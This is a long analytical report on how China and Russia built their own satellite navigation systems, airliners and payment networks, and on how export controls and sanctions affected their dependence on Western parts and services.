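In September 2003 the European Commission announced that China would also join Galileo. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (Matias, 2007) puts China's promised contribution at €230 million or more. Times Higher Education's *China and Europe* gives €200 million, including €70 million for the development phase. According to SpaceNews, China would spend almost all the money at home, on ground equipment and building up its own navigation industry. It was also supplying search-and-rescue equipment for four of Galileo's test satellites.

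Europe wanted access to the Chinese market, while China, in Matias's view, wanted European technology and an end to American dominance of satellite navigation. The United States objected that the cooperation would help modernise the Chinese army. In October 2004 China took a seat on the Galileo Joint Undertaking, but an official there told the Financial Times that the agreement "explicitly excluded" China from confidential matters. China also had no access to the encrypted signal.

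By 2007 Europe had shut China out of the major decisions on Galileo. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* attributes this to security concerns and the collapse of the plan to finance Galileo partly with private money. Once the EU budget was paying for everything, Europe had less need of a Chinese contribution.

China was already building its own system when Europe shut it out of Galileo, so the exclusion was not what prompted it. A Chinese white paper had made an independent system a priority in 2000, and the preamble to the Galileo agreement, in the text that the UK government published, recognises how advanced BeiDou already was. China began building BeiDou-2 in 2004, the year it took its seat on the Joint Undertaking. It seems to have pursued Galileo and its own system at the same time until it was shut out of Galileo. In November 2006 the state news agency announced that BeiDou would offer an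 open service to the public, which made it a competitor to Galileo in the market Europe had hoped to enter.

### The argument over frequencies

China launched the first BeiDou-2 satellite in April 2007 to claim frequencies it had reserved with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), SpaceNews reported. Europe had done the same with Galileo. But the Chinese signals overlapped with Galileo's encrypted signal and the American M-code.

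BeiDou-2's main open signal is at 1561.098 MHz, within the lower of the two frequency bands where Galileo's encrypted signal is strongest. European forces therefore couldn't jam the Chinese signal in a war without jamming part of their own. The United States had objected to Galileo for much the same reason.

The analyst Eric Hagt wondered in the Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) whether this was "payback" for China's treatment in Galileo. SpaceNews suggested that China might be using the overlap to make Europe clarify its role in the project, or might not have settled on its frequencies yet. Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know which explanation is right.

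Europe asked the ITU to decide, though neither side was alleging interference. According to SpaceNews, the ITU had previously ruled only when someone alleged interference, and then gave priority to whoever came first. The China Satellite Navigation Project Center's *Views on Compatibility and Interoperability* (2009) defined compatible systems as ones that do not harm each other's performance, and acknowledged that some frequencies overlapped. By that definition, overlapping signals can be compatible even if neither side can jam the other's without hurting its own. China kept the signal and later added an open one centred on the same frequency as those of GPS and Galileo, which made chip makers' work easier.

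### From Asia to the whole world

BeiDou-2 worked like GPS. Its satellites carried atomic clocks, and its receivers didn't have to transmit, so an unlimited number of people could use it and soldiers could do so without revealing their positions.

Each receiver now needed at least four satellites in view. GPS needs 24 satellites to provide this everywhere, but China started with Asia and chose orbits that suited the region. Five satellites stayed over the equator in geostationary orbit and continued BeiDou-1's messaging service. Another five circled the Earth once a day in tilted orbits, tracing a figure of eight over the region. These passed high overhead, where buildings were less likely to block their signals. Four more flew in lower orbits, and China opened a regional service with these 14 satellites at the end of 2012.

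The first BeiDou-2 satellite used only Chinese clocks and had problems keeping time, so later ones carried Swiss clocks as backups. Pollpeter and colleagues judged the Chinese clocks competitive with those on older GPS satellites but worse than those on the satellites the United States had been launching since 2010. In 2007, electromagnetic interference degraded BeiDou's signals so badly that it threatened the programme, until a team of student engineers from a defence university found a solution.

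BeiDou-2 gave China experience with satellite clocks and GPS-style signals before it had to pay for global coverage. Chip makers also had almost eight years to add BeiDou to their products before it worked worldwide.

For BeiDou-3, China put 24 satellites in medium orbits that cover the whole world and six in high orbits that favour Asia. The operator of a global system has to keep correcting satellites on the far side of the Earth, which the United States does with the help of monitoring stations around the world. China had few places to put such stations abroad, so its engineers gave the satellites radio links to measure their distances from each other and pass on data. This allowed stations in China to keep the whole system up to date.

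China declared BeiDou-3 complete in July 2020. Between 2000 and September 2026, it launched 64 BeiDou satellites across all generations on 47 rockets (China Daily, *Beidou to go global with new satellites*, 2026). All the rockets were Chinese, whereas Europe had launched more than half its Galileo satellites on Russian and American ones.

### High costs and few users

Pollpeter and colleagues put the cost of expanding BeiDou to a global system at about $8 billion. Other governments were paying similar amounts, so China's reputation for low-cost space programs did not seem to apply to navigation. Wilson cites reported spending of $2.57 billion from 1994 to 2012 and plans for another $6.4 billion to $8 billion by 2020. The total of $9 billion to $10.6 billion is somewhat less than Europe's spending on satellite navigation by the same date. But most of the Chinese total is planned spending,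 while auditors have examined much of the European spending.

In its early years, few people wanted BeiDou. GPS still had 95 per cent of the Chinese receiver market in 2010. BeiDou had 120,000 users in 2012, although its designers had planned for 800,000. A basic BeiDou receiver cost several times as much as a similar GPS one, and Chinese-made receivers generally performed worse than imports. Even Chinese border patrols, which used BeiDou to communicate, seemed to turn to GPS when they needed a precise position. Fishing crews were better customers, since they didn't need great accuracy and could use BeiDou's messaging to call for help.

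These figures are out of date, but they show that a government gains little from launching satellites if nobody buys the receivers. In 2013 officials wanted BeiDou to have 15 to 20 per cent of the Chinese market by 2015 and at least 70 per cent by 2020.

### How BeiDou got into trucks and phones

The government created some of the demand by ordering people to use BeiDou. Wilson reports that by 2017 nine provinces required receivers on 80 per cent of their buses and trucks. Manufacturers had to fit them to new heavy trucks, and fishing boat owners could get subsidies to buy them. These rules gave Chinese companies a guaranteed market while their products were still expensive. As with Airbus's early aircraft, this probably helped them bring their costs down.

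Chinese receiver makers also got tax breaks, cheap state loans and preference in government purchasing. One of them, UniStrong, bought the American company Hemisphere GPS in 2013 and acquired its high-precision technology. Chinese firms saw BeiDou's technical specifications before foreign companies did, and China did not let the American chip maker Qualcomm join its standards committee.

Phones spread BeiDou much further than trucks did, and chips that use several satellite systems at once made this possible. China published the details needed to build receivers in 2013. Adding BeiDou to a chip took a company a year or two, mostly for software work, and required little extra hardware. Qualcomm supplied the technology for the first phone to use both GPS and BeiDou, a version of Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 that went on sale in China in 2013. Phone buyers got better positioning in cities at almost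 no extra cost, without giving up GPS.

By the end of 2025, nearly 1.4 billion smartphones in China could use BeiDou, about 98 per cent of the country's mobile phones, according to figures from the Chinese industry association in Xinhua's *China's satellite navigation industry reports growth in 2025* (2026). The association's report a year earlier, as summarised by the Chinese government, gave only 288 million, but that was probably the number sold that year.

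Most of these phones can also use GPS, so this doesn't mean BeiDou has replaced it. But if China lost GPS tomorrow, most of its phone users might hardly notice, which is a large part of what BeiDou's supporters wanted.

The association also counted almost 42 million BeiDou devices outside consumer electronics in mid-2026, 27 per cent more than a year before (*Expansión del sistema de navegación BeiDou* (2026)). About 10 million cars and 26 million electric bicycles with BeiDou entered the Chinese market in the first half of the year. Official figures for how often people use the system are less helpful, because they must measure different things. The same article gives more than 100 million requests a day, while People's Daily's *BeiDou Navigation Satellite System drives economic growth and social development* (2026) reports a trillion in one day from a single map company, Amap.

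The military results are harder to assess, although the army's needs came first. Wilson found little public information but thought China was almost certainly fitting its missiles to use both GPS and BeiDou. If so, China could jam GPS in a war and still guide its own weapons.

### An industry worth 629 billion yuan

The industry association puts the output of China's satellite navigation industry at 629 billion yuan (about $92 billion) in 2025, up 9.24 per cent from 2024. The figure of 1.33 trillion yuan in some reports includes satellite imaging, digital mapping and mobile communications, according to GPS World's *China's BeiDou-charged navigation industry reached $195B in 2025*.

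Even the smaller figure is a poor measure of what China gained by building BeiDou. In 2024, chips, algorithms and devices accounted for less than a third of the industry's output of 575.8 billion yuan. Much of the rest comes from services such as maps and delivery apps, many of which would exist even if China had only GPS. The industry is growing more slowly than in 2015, when its output rose by 29 per cent. The government wants output to pass a trillion yuan within five years, which would require growth of just under 10 per cent a year.

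China's satellite navigation office finished upgrading the BeiDou satellites in July 2026. It says BeiDou is accurate to within 10 metres worldwide, and to within 30 centimetres horizontally for receivers that use its correction signal (Xinhua's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System completes in-orbit upgrade* (2026)). The 10-metre figure is conservative, and ordinary receivers are usually more accurate.

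### Selling BeiDou abroad

China first sought foreign users for BeiDou in nearby countries. In 2013 it signed an agreement worth about 2 billion yuan to bring BeiDou to Thailand's public services, and reportedly paid for most of it as foreign aid. Heavily subsidised deals with Brunei, Laos and Pakistan followed. The deals let China build local correction stations, which made BeiDou more accurate in those countries.

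The sparse coverage of GPS monitoring stations in some regions gave BeiDou an opportunity. Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden (2023) note in *China's BeiDou* that none of the 16 GPS stations is in Southeast Asia and only two are in Africa. They found that in several parts of the world, BeiDou and its ground stations provide the most accurate positions that people can easily get. They also warn that countries relying on Chinese equipment could become vulnerable to surveillance or disruption.

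Chinese officials now say that BeiDou products have reached more than 140 countries. Xinhua's *China pushes BeiDou navigation system deeper into global markets* (2026) quotes an official from Hunan province who claims that BeiDou has 58 per cent of the market in countries that have joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Hunan has a large BeiDou industry and was hosting a trade summit at the time, so he had a reason to overstate the share. He also didn't define the market, and if he was counting every phone whose chip can use BeiDou, the figure would include many people who have never heard of the system.

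The evidence of use is firmer in particular places. Peru's Chancay port uses BeiDou to manage its operations, a Cambodian taxi service uses it to dispatch cars, and a Chinese oil company uses it for surveys in the Saudi desert. Several of these projects involve Chinese companies or Chinese-built infrastructure, so they are weaker evidence that foreigners are choosing BeiDou for themselves. International bodies for shipping, aviation and search and rescue have included BeiDou in their standards, which makes it easier for foreign companies to adopt.

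The United States began talks with China on civilian satellite navigation in 2014, but Congress later restricted the American armed forces' use of BeiDou and GLONASS. In 2016 Taiwan's science ministry warned that China could track people whose phones used BeiDou. A Qualcomm manager told Wilson that he knew of no way to do this with a phone that only receives signals. Engineers also expected phone makers to leave out the messaging service, because a transmitter would add cost and drain the battery.

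They were wrong about the messaging. By October 2026, more than 70 phone models supported it, and a Chinese executive told People's Daily that over 450 million users had activated it. Not all of those users necessarily use it, but the tracking concern is now harder to dismiss for these phones.

### The next system

China plans to launch three test satellites for BeiDou's successor by 2027, start building the full system in 2029 and finish it by 2035 (Mansfield (2024), in *China advances next-generation BeiDou satellite navigation system*). Yang Yuanxi, BeiDou's deputy chief designer, told China Daily that the satellites will have laser as well as radio links, stronger protection against interference and several new kinds of atomic clock. They should be able to keep time without continuous help from the ground, so an attack on the control centres would do less immediate damage.

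China also plans to add small, fairly cheap satellites in low orbits. A satellite closer to the ground can provide a stronger signal, which is harder to jam. But each one covers a smaller area, so China will need many of them.

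## What Russian and Chinese projects still had to import

China put Swiss clocks in its BeiDou satellites as backups, and nobody cut off the supply. Russia used foreign parts in its newer navigation satellites and airliners, but lost access to some of them in 2014 and to almost all of them in 2022. China's C919 airliner carries passengers every day, but it uses engines that the US government refused to license for five weeks in 2025 and could refuse to license again.

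### GLONASS runs short of satellites

The Soviet Union began developing GLONASS in 1976 and launched the first satellite in 1982. By early 1996 Russia had a full set of 24 working satellites, but by 2002 only seven still worked. With so few, a receiver would usually pick up signals from only two or three of the four satellites it needs.

GLONASS declined in the 1990s because its satellites were short-lived and Russia's space budget collapsed, not because of a foreign supplier. The satellites had a design life of only three years, so Russia had to replace eight a year to keep the number steady. That required almost three Proton launches a year, each carrying three satellites. But the space budget fell by about 80 per cent between 1989 and 1999, and in the nearly five years after December 1995 Russia launched only three GLONASS satellites. GPS satellites of the same period had a design life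 of seven and a half years, and many lasted much longer, so the United States could have got through a similar budget crisis with far less damage.

Weak electronics were part of the problem. They could not withstand a vacuum or extreme temperatures, so Soviet engineers sealed them in a gas-filled container. The container was heavy, and a leak could ruin the satellite.

In 2001 the Russian government approved a ten-year programme to rebuild Glonass, and rising oil revenue helped pay for it. The new satellite model, Glonass-M, was designed to last seven years, which cut replacements to three or four a year. Russia was close to a full constellation in December 2010 when technicians put too much fuel into a rocket's upper stage, and three satellites fell into the Pacific. The constellation returned to 24 satellites in late 2011. The government budgeted more than 320 billion roubles for 2012 to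 2020, over $10 billion at the 2012 exchange rate, but later reduced the budget.

Getting phones to support GLONASS was comparatively easy. Around 2010 Russian officials threatened a 25 per cent import duty on devices that could use only GPS, and in 2011 Apple's iPhone 4S supported GLONASS. As with Galileo, most of the chips were American or Asian, so Russians were using foreign electronics to receive the GLONASS signal.

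### Foreign chips in orbit

GLONASS satellites fly about 19,100 kilometres up, where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast charged particles. These particles can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or slowly wreck a transistor. The best radiation-hardened chips, which are made to withstand them, came from the United States and Europe.

Better electronics allowed engineers at Reshetnev, the Siberian company that builds the satellites, to do without the gas-filled container. Glonass-K, first launched in 2011, was about a third lighter than Glonass-M and had a longer design life of ten years, but it depended heavily on imported parts.

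After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States stopped approving exports of advanced technology that could help the Russian military. Reshetnev had planned to build only two Glonass-K satellites before moving to the more capable K2. Instead it ordered nine more of the simpler ones, and the first K2 did not fly until August 2023.

Russia kept the service running in the meantime by launching finished Glonass-M satellites from storage as old ones failed. Many satellites also outlasted their design life. But the last stored Glonass-M went up in November 2022, and from 2021 to 2025 Russia launched only six GLONASS satellites of any kind. At that rate, each one would have to last 20 years to keep 24 in service.

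Launches became more frequent in 2026. On 24 August, Russia launched its first Glonass-K in almost a year (Podvig 2026, *Launch of a Glonass-K navigation satellite from Plesetsk*). Podvig, who tracks Russian military launches, believes that two more GLONASS satellites reached orbit, one on 18 September (*Launch of a Glonass satellite*) and one on 7 November (*Glonass satellite in orbit*). Russia evidently still has enough electronics to build the satellites, but the launches don't show how much of that equipment is Russian-made.

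The head of the Russian space agency promised in September that GLONASS's error would fall from 8 metres to 2.8 metres in 2027 (Калинина, 2026, *Система ГЛОНАСС скоро будет определять местоположение с точностью до 2,8 м*). The service still works. Sanctions seem to have delayed its newer satellites by years, but the lack of money in the 1990s did it much more harm.

### Two Russian airliners with Western parts

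The Sukhoi Superjet, a regional airliner with about 100 seats, entered service in 2011. Its designers wanted to sell it abroad, so they chose suppliers that foreign airlines already knew. Safran of France and Saturn of Russia made the engine together, with Safran responsible for the core, where the fuel burns. The cockpit electronics came from Thales of France, the flight controls from Liebherr of Germany, and the small auxiliary engine that provides power on the ground from Honeywell of the United States.

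These choices helped the Superjet win European certification in 2012, but it was not a commercial success. Its main Western customer, the Mexican airline Interjet, had such trouble getting spare parts that it stripped some of its Superjets to keep others flying. The US government also had a say in where Russia could sell the aircraft, because it contained American parts. In 2018 the manufacturer was considering a version with less than 10 per cent American content, so that it could sell to Iran without a US licence.

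The larger MC-21, which competes with the A320, first flew in 2017 with engines from Pratt & Whitney. American and Japanese companies supplied the carbon fibre for its wings until the United States put two of the Russian firms involved on an export blacklist in 2018. Russia developed its own material, and an MC-21 with a Russian-made composite wing flew in December 2021. Airlines were due to get their first MC-21s, still with American engines, in September 2022.

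Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and Western governments banned exports of aircraft and parts to Russia. Russian airlines kept their Airbuses and Boeings flying, partly with spares bought through other countries. A manufacturer can't easily rely on such purchases, because it needs a steady supply of identical parts and technical help to certify them. The Russian government decided to replace every foreign system in both airliners.

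### Replacing everything at once

In June 2022 the Russian government approved a plan to build more than 1,000 aircraft by 2030, with 770 billion roubles of funding (about $9 billion at the exchange rate of September 2026). The plan included 142 Superjets and 270 MC-21s. The first MC-21s were to arrive in 2024, and deliveries would rise to 72 a year by 2029.

Engineers had to replace about 40 imported systems on the Superjet and about 80 on the MC-21. Russia already had its own engine for the MC-21, the PD-14. Work on it began in 2008, and the Russian regulator certified it in 2018. But the aircraft also needed new hydraulics, air conditioning, cockpit electronics and much else, and changing one system often means changing those it connects to. An MC-21 with largely Russian systems did not fly until April 2025.

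The Superjet had no replacement engine ready. Its new engine, the PD-8, first powered a Superjet in March 2025, almost 14 years after the original version of the aircraft entered service.

The all-Russian MC-21 is also almost six tonnes heavier than the version with Western systems. An airliner has a maximum take-off weight, so a heavier plane can carry less fuel or fewer passengers. The MC-21's range with 175 passengers fell from about 5,100 kilometres to about 3,830. At that range it can't fly a full load nonstop from Moscow to Irkutsk, where it is built.

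The 2022 plan called for airlines to have 40 MC-21s by the end of 2026. They have none, and Aeroflot's first is due in late 2027, five years after the date planned for the version with American engines. The plan also called for 42 new Superjets by the end of 2025, but the manufacturer had delivered none by then.

### The C919 and its American suppliers

COMAC, the state company that makes the C919, set out in 2008 to build an airliner that could compete with the 737 and the A320. Most of the airframe comes from Chinese factories, including the wings, fuselage and tail. These are the main systems that come from Western companies or their joint ventures in China:

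| System | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Engines (LEAP-1C) | CFM (United States and France) |
| Flight-control electronics, auxiliary engine, wheels and brakes | Honeywell (United States) |
| Central computers and cockpit displays | GE and the Chinese company AVIC |
| Radios and electrical power | Collins (United States) |
| Fuel and hydraulic systems | Parker (United States) |
| Landing gear and air conditioning | Liebherr (Germany) |
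| Wiring | Safran and a COMAC subsidiary |

Travel Extra's *COMAC slashes C919 delivery target by two thirds as supply chain creaks* counts 48 American, 26 European and 14 Chinese suppliers for the C919. The US government can restrict exports from all 48 American companies. These numbers don't measure each country's share of the aircraft's value, since a supplier of seat belts counts as much as a supplier of engines.

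Joint ventures bring factories and skills to China but may not remove the need for an American licence. They have also attracted suspicion in the United States. In a letter to the defence secretary, the House China Select Committee (2026) cited Safran's wiring venture as an example of work that could help the Chinese military.

### Five weeks without licences

In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department suspended some licences for sales to COMAC. The New York Times linked the decision to China's recent limits on exports of critical minerals, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker Comac* (2025). The Air Current, an industry publication, reported that the suspension also stopped sales of GE engines for COMAC's smaller airliner, the C909, and of parts from Honeywell and Collins. The suspension ended in early July, after the two governments reached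 an agreement in London on rare earths.

The suspension explains only part of COMAC's delivery shortfall in 2025. The company had aimed to deliver 75 C919s that year, later cut the target to 25, and delivered 15. At a rate of 75 a year, five weeks of lost production would account for about seven of the 60 undelivered aircraft. COMAC had delivered only 13 in 2024, when no suspension was in force. Its three main customers also seem to have doubted the original target, since together they expected only 32 aircraft, according to the stock exchange filings in ch-aviation's *COMAC trims C919 deliveries in 2025* (2025).

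COMAC planned to make about 28 C919s in 2026. According to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026), it had delivered 11 by the end of September, bringing total deliveries to 43. Airbus delivers 43 airliners in about three weeks.

| Aircraft | Planned deliveries | Actual deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Superjet with Russian systems | 42 by the end of 2025 | None by then |
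| MC-21 | 40 by the end of 2026 | None |
| C919 in 2025 | 75, later 25 | 15 |
| C919 in 2026 | About 28 | 11 by the end of September |

Chen's *Maker of China's C919 jet weighs supply chain weaknesses amid delivery delays* cites a source at COMAC who blamed the delays on both the company's reliance on foreign suppliers and a persistent shortage of workers. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* puts more weight on the trade conflict. It reports that COMAC's deliveries of all models fell by 35 per cent in 2026 as engines and avionics became harder to get.

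The US Commerce Department has applied milder pressure by limiting the number of parts it licenses for COMAC so that the company can't build up a stock, according to *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Officials had also drafted a rule that would require a licence for aviation hydraulic fluid. Another report, *USA begrenzen Lieferungen von Flugzeugteilen an Comac*, says it isn't known whether the limits cover engines.

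COMAC would soon have to stop production if the licences were suspended again, unless it had a stock of engines. If a Chinese engine were ready for airline service at the end of 2029, COMAC would need 168 imported engines, plus spares, to build 28 aircraft a year until then.

### China's own engine

The state company AECC is developing that engine, the CJ-1000A. The engine has completed most of its certification tests and may get approval from the Chinese regulator in 2027 or 2028, according to 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*. The tests include high-altitude flight, icing, and ingestion of water and birds. COMAC then has to certify the C919 with the new engine before airlines can fly that version.

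The developers want the engine to burn 7 per cent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, which would be remarkable for a company making its first large airliner engine. Airlines will only learn the true figure, and how often the engine needs repairs, after flying it for a few years. Even a mediocre engine would serve the purpose described by Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, who thinks it is meant to guarantee a supply and give airlines a choice, and that China need not replace imported engines altogether.

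How much all this has cost the Chinese state depends on what is counted. Press reports have often put the cost of developing the C919 at around $9 billion. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received $49 billion to $72 billion in state-related support. His estimate covers the whole company, which has several aircraft, and includes money from state investors and banks, some of which COMAC may repay. A loan on easy terms is worth much less to the company than a grant of the same size, but outsiders seldom know the terms. Neither figure includes the benefit of having state airlines as customers, which may be large but is hard to price.

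### Permission to fly abroad

The C919 flew its first international route in August 2026, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. Its only foreign orders in 2025 came from airlines in Brunei and Cambodia, according to The Standard's *China's COMAC falls behind on C919 aircraft delivery targets, filings show*. An executive at the group that owns Malaysia Airlines said the aircraft would have better prospects with Western certification (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*).

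*EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) cites sources who said in July 2026 that European test pilots were finishing their flights and had found no major hardware risks. The sources could not say when approval would come. China also had some leverage, because Airbus depends on Chinese customers. For several months, China's regulator had held up the approvals that new Airbus aircraft needed to enter service there, reportedly to press its European counterpart to move faster (Noude, 2026, *Le C919 contre l'A320*).

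European approval would at first cover only the C919 with the LEAP engine. A version with the CJ-1000A would need separate approval, and foreign airlines would want to know who could repair an unfamiliar engine far from China. According to CAPA, replacing Western systems gives Beijing more control but could make the aircraft harder to export.

The C919 has a secure market in China, but only a small share of it. Chinese-built airliners made up 4.9 per cent of the country's passenger fleet at the end of September, and most of those were the smaller C909 (马 (2026), in *国产客机C909今年已载客超814万*).

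### The time that imports save

The C919 entered service in May 2023 with imported LEAP engines, and it carried about 4.5 million people in the first nine months of 2026. If COMAC had waited for a Chinese engine, the aircraft would still be years from carrying passengers. COMAC has used those years to train workers, find faults and learn from airlines how the aircraft performs. Airbus also saved time by choosing American engines for its first airliner, and the US government had no wish to stop it.

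Importing parts saves money only if deliveries begin before the supplier pulls out. The Superjet was in service for more than ten years with its French-Russian engine. The MC-21 lost its Western parts a few months before the first delivery, so Russia paid to design the aircraft around them and then paid again to remove them.

Buying foreign parts also creates a risk that grows as the project succeeds. The supplier's government gains little by refusing parts for a prototype, but a refusal does much more damage once airlines depend on the aircraft and a factory employs thousands of people to build it. The buyer can reduce the risk by stockpiling parts, qualifying another supplier or developing a replacement early, as Russia did with the PD-14, but all of these cost money while the imported part still works.

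### What a cut-off costs the supplier

Critics of export controls argue that refusing a licence also hurts the country that refuses it, because its companies lose a customer and that customer has a new reason to develop a substitute and stop buying from them permanently.

The lost sales have been small in all three cases. GLONASS needed chips for only a few satellites a year. Pratt & Whitney lost engine sales for a Russian airliner that no airline had yet received. COMAC delivered 13 C919s in 2024, which needed 26 engines, while CFM delivered more than 1,400 LEAPs that year, mostly for Airbus and Boeing. The loss would be more serious if COMAC reached its targets. China could also retaliate against GE's large business supplying and repairing engines for the Western aircraft that Chinese airlines fly.

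The argument about substitutes has more support, particularly in Russia's case. Sanctions turned Russia's partial effort to replace foreign parts into a complete one. If Russia eventually builds the MC-21 in large numbers, Western suppliers will have lost their influence over it. But the work has been slow. The first K2 satellite flew nine years after the United States restricted chip exports, and the MC-21 will be at least five years late. In both cases the delay was probably what the supplier's government wanted, since it was trying to weaken Russia's military and economy and had little interest in keeping Russian customers.

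It is too early to tell whether the 2025 suspension of licences will speed up certification of the CJ-1000A, the Chinese engine for the C919. China had already been working on the engine for years. *China-US jet engine deal to boost C919 production, Comac's EU market ambitions* (Jennings) quotes analysts who thought Beijing was determined to speed up its own technology even after the licences returned. More money and political attention may help, but the engine still has to pass the same tests, and there is no public evidence that it will now be certified sooner.

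China regained access to imported engines in 2025 because its own export controls on rare earths were hurting many American industries. In October 2026, companies that make heat-resistant coatings for jet engines were still short of material. Russia had no comparable leverage over its foreign aircraft suppliers. Western manufacturers bought Russian titanium, but they had begun finding other sources, and Russia's threat to their supply was not enough to make them resume supplying parts.

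## How Russia, China and Europe built separate payment networks

Payment networks cost much less to build than satellites or airliners, but getting people to use them is very hard. Russia's central bank set up a company with 4.3 billion roubles of capital, roughly $100 million at the late-2014 exchange rate, to run a national card scheme. Europe has spent about €19 billion on Galileo. To get people to use their payment networks, Russia ordered them to and China kept foreign card schemes out of its home market for years, while Europe has mostly tried persuasion.

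### Why the first cards are worth so little

A card from a new payment network, unlike an extra navigation signal, is useless until shops accept it, and shops have little reason to accept it until customers carry it.

Suppose a shop takes 20,000 card payments a year, averaging €30. Visa and Mastercard charge it 1 per cent, and a new European scheme charges 0.5 per cent. The shop would save 15 cents on each payment that moved to the new scheme. If updating its terminals and accounts costs €150 a year, it needs 1,000 such payments to break even, or 5 per cent of the total. If only 1 per cent of customers have the new card, the shop turns it down. Those customers can't use the card anywhere, so they stop carrying it. If 10 per cent of customers had started with the card, shops would have accepted it and more people would have wanted it.

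The new scheme can't offer the shop many extra sales either, because nearly all its customers already have a Visa or Mastercard. A government can get past the 5 per cent mark by forcing customers to carry the card, shops to accept it, or both.

### Russia moves card processing home

On 20 March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States imposed sanctions on Bank Rossiya, which it linked to senior Russian officials. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the bank's cards the next day. They also cut off SMP Bank because its main owners were under sanctions, but within days they decided that the sanctions didn't cover the bank itself and reconnected it. In December they stopped serving cards in Crimea.

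Only a few banks lost service, but even a payment between two Moscow banks could depend on Visa's or Mastercard's computers abroad. A law passed that May required large security deposits from foreign card schemes. Parliament later waived the deposits for schemes that handed their domestic processing to a Russian operator. The Bank of Russia created that operator, the National Payment Card System (NSPK), in 2014. Visa and Mastercard moved their Russian payments to it in the first half of 2015 and kept their brands, their fees and a large market.

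After that, a shop's bank sent the details of a Visa payment to NSPK. NSPK used the first digits of the card number to identify the customer's bank and asked it to approve the payment. The two banks then settled in roubles through accounts at the central bank. Payments with foreign cards or at shops abroad still required Visa.

NSPK's own card scheme, Mir, issued its first cards in December 2015. DL News, which covers cryptocurrency, reports that few people took them up until 2017, when a new law required public employers to pay wages to Mir cards. Banks also had to give the cards to pensioners and people receiving benefits. The same law required shops with annual sales above 40 million roubles to accept Mir from October 2017. The government later lowered the threshold to 20 million.

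Even with these rules, Mir grew slowly. It had 25.7 per cent of the market in the last quarter of 2021, according to Interfax (2026). Most Russians who could choose evidently preferred a card that also worked abroad.

### March 2022

On 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard announced that they were suspending their Russian business. Within a week, cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, and foreign cards stopped working in Russia.

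Inside Russia, people went on paying with their Visa and Mastercard cards because NSPK was already processing those payments. Mir had only about a quarter of the market at that point, so the 2014 law on processing did more than the Mir card to keep card payments working in shops. Banks let customers use the foreign-branded cards past their expiry dates, which also helped when card makers ran short of imported chips. Phone payments were more vulnerable, as Apple Pay and Google Pay stopped working for Russian cards and Apple soon dropped support for Mir as well.

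Alla Bakina, who heads the central bank's payment system department, said in May 2026 that Visa and Mastercard cards had fallen to less than 17 per cent of the market. The number of these cards in Russia was down by a quarter in the second quarter of the year, according to ПРАЙМ's *Количество карт Visa и Mastercard снизилось в России на четверть* (2026). РБК's *Банки добились от НСПК отсрочки снижения межбанковских вознаграждений по Visa и Mastercard* (2026) reports that banks persuaded NSPK to wait another year before cutting the fee that a customer's bank earns on these cards.

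Russian banks had issued more than 520 million Mir cards by the middle of 2026, three times as many as at the start of 2023, according to central bank figures in ПРАЙМ's *Количество карт "Мир" с начала 2023 года выросло в три раза* (2026). This is about three and a half cards for every person in Russia, so many must be unused. The number grew by 4 per cent in the following quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's *ЦБ отметил рост числа выпущенных банками карт "Мир"* (2026). An analyst quoted by DL News puts Mir's share of the payments market at 80 per cent, which fits Bakina's figure for the foreign cards.

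Mir's backers wanted payments inside Russia to keep working whatever foreign companies did, and they succeeded. But Mir grew mostly because of legal orders and because its competitors left. A country where Visa and Mastercard still operate can't count on them leaving.

### Why Mir stopped at the border

Russians who wanted to pay abroad first turned to cards carrying both the Mir and UnionPay brands. UnionPay is the main Chinese card scheme, and shops and cash machines in more than 180 countries and territories accept its cards. But by April 2022 UnionPay was reportedly refusing to work with sanctioned Russian banks, and many foreign shops and banks later rejected Russian-issued UnionPay cards.

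Mir itself did better for a few months. Five Turkish banks accepted it, which suited both Russian tourists and Turkish hotels. On 15 September 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned NSPK's chief executive and warned that foreign banks making new or wider agreements with NSPK risked supporting Russian efforts to evade sanctions. Two private Turkish banks dropped Mir within a week, and the three state-owned ones followed by the end of the month. Banks in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam also stopped or restricted the cards.

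In these cases Washington used secondary sanctions, which punish a foreign company for dealing with someone who is already under sanctions. The Turkish banks had broken no Turkish law, and Mir payments didn't pass through the United States, but the banks needed access to dollars much more than business from Russian tourists. In February 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on NSPK itself, and most banks in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan stopped accepting Mir cards within weeks.

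Mir cards still work in several places that have little American business to lose. They are accepted in Belarus and in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that Russia recognises as independent (www1.ru, 2025). Some Cuban shops and cash machines also take them.

### Replacing SWIFT inside Russia

When Western politicians talked in 2014 of disconnecting Russia from SWIFT, the country's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS. In its early years it worked only on weekdays and limited the size of messages. By 2021 it carried about a fifth of messages between Russian banks.

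In March 2022 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. It added three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest. The banks could send domestic messages through SPFS instead, and in October 2023 the central bank banned foreign messaging systems for payments within Russia. SPFS therefore met its original aim, although, as with Mir, it took a legal order to displace the foreign competitor.

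SPFS has been used less across borders. According to *Infrastructural geoeconomics*, the Russian parliament approved it for foreign use in 2019, Belarus joined in 2021 and Iran joined in 2022. At the start of 2024 the central bank counted 159 foreign users in 20 countries. It no longer publishes their names because it wants to protect them from sanctions. That June the European Union banned its companies outside Russia from connecting to SPFS, and in November the US Treasury warned that foreign banks joining it could face sanctions.

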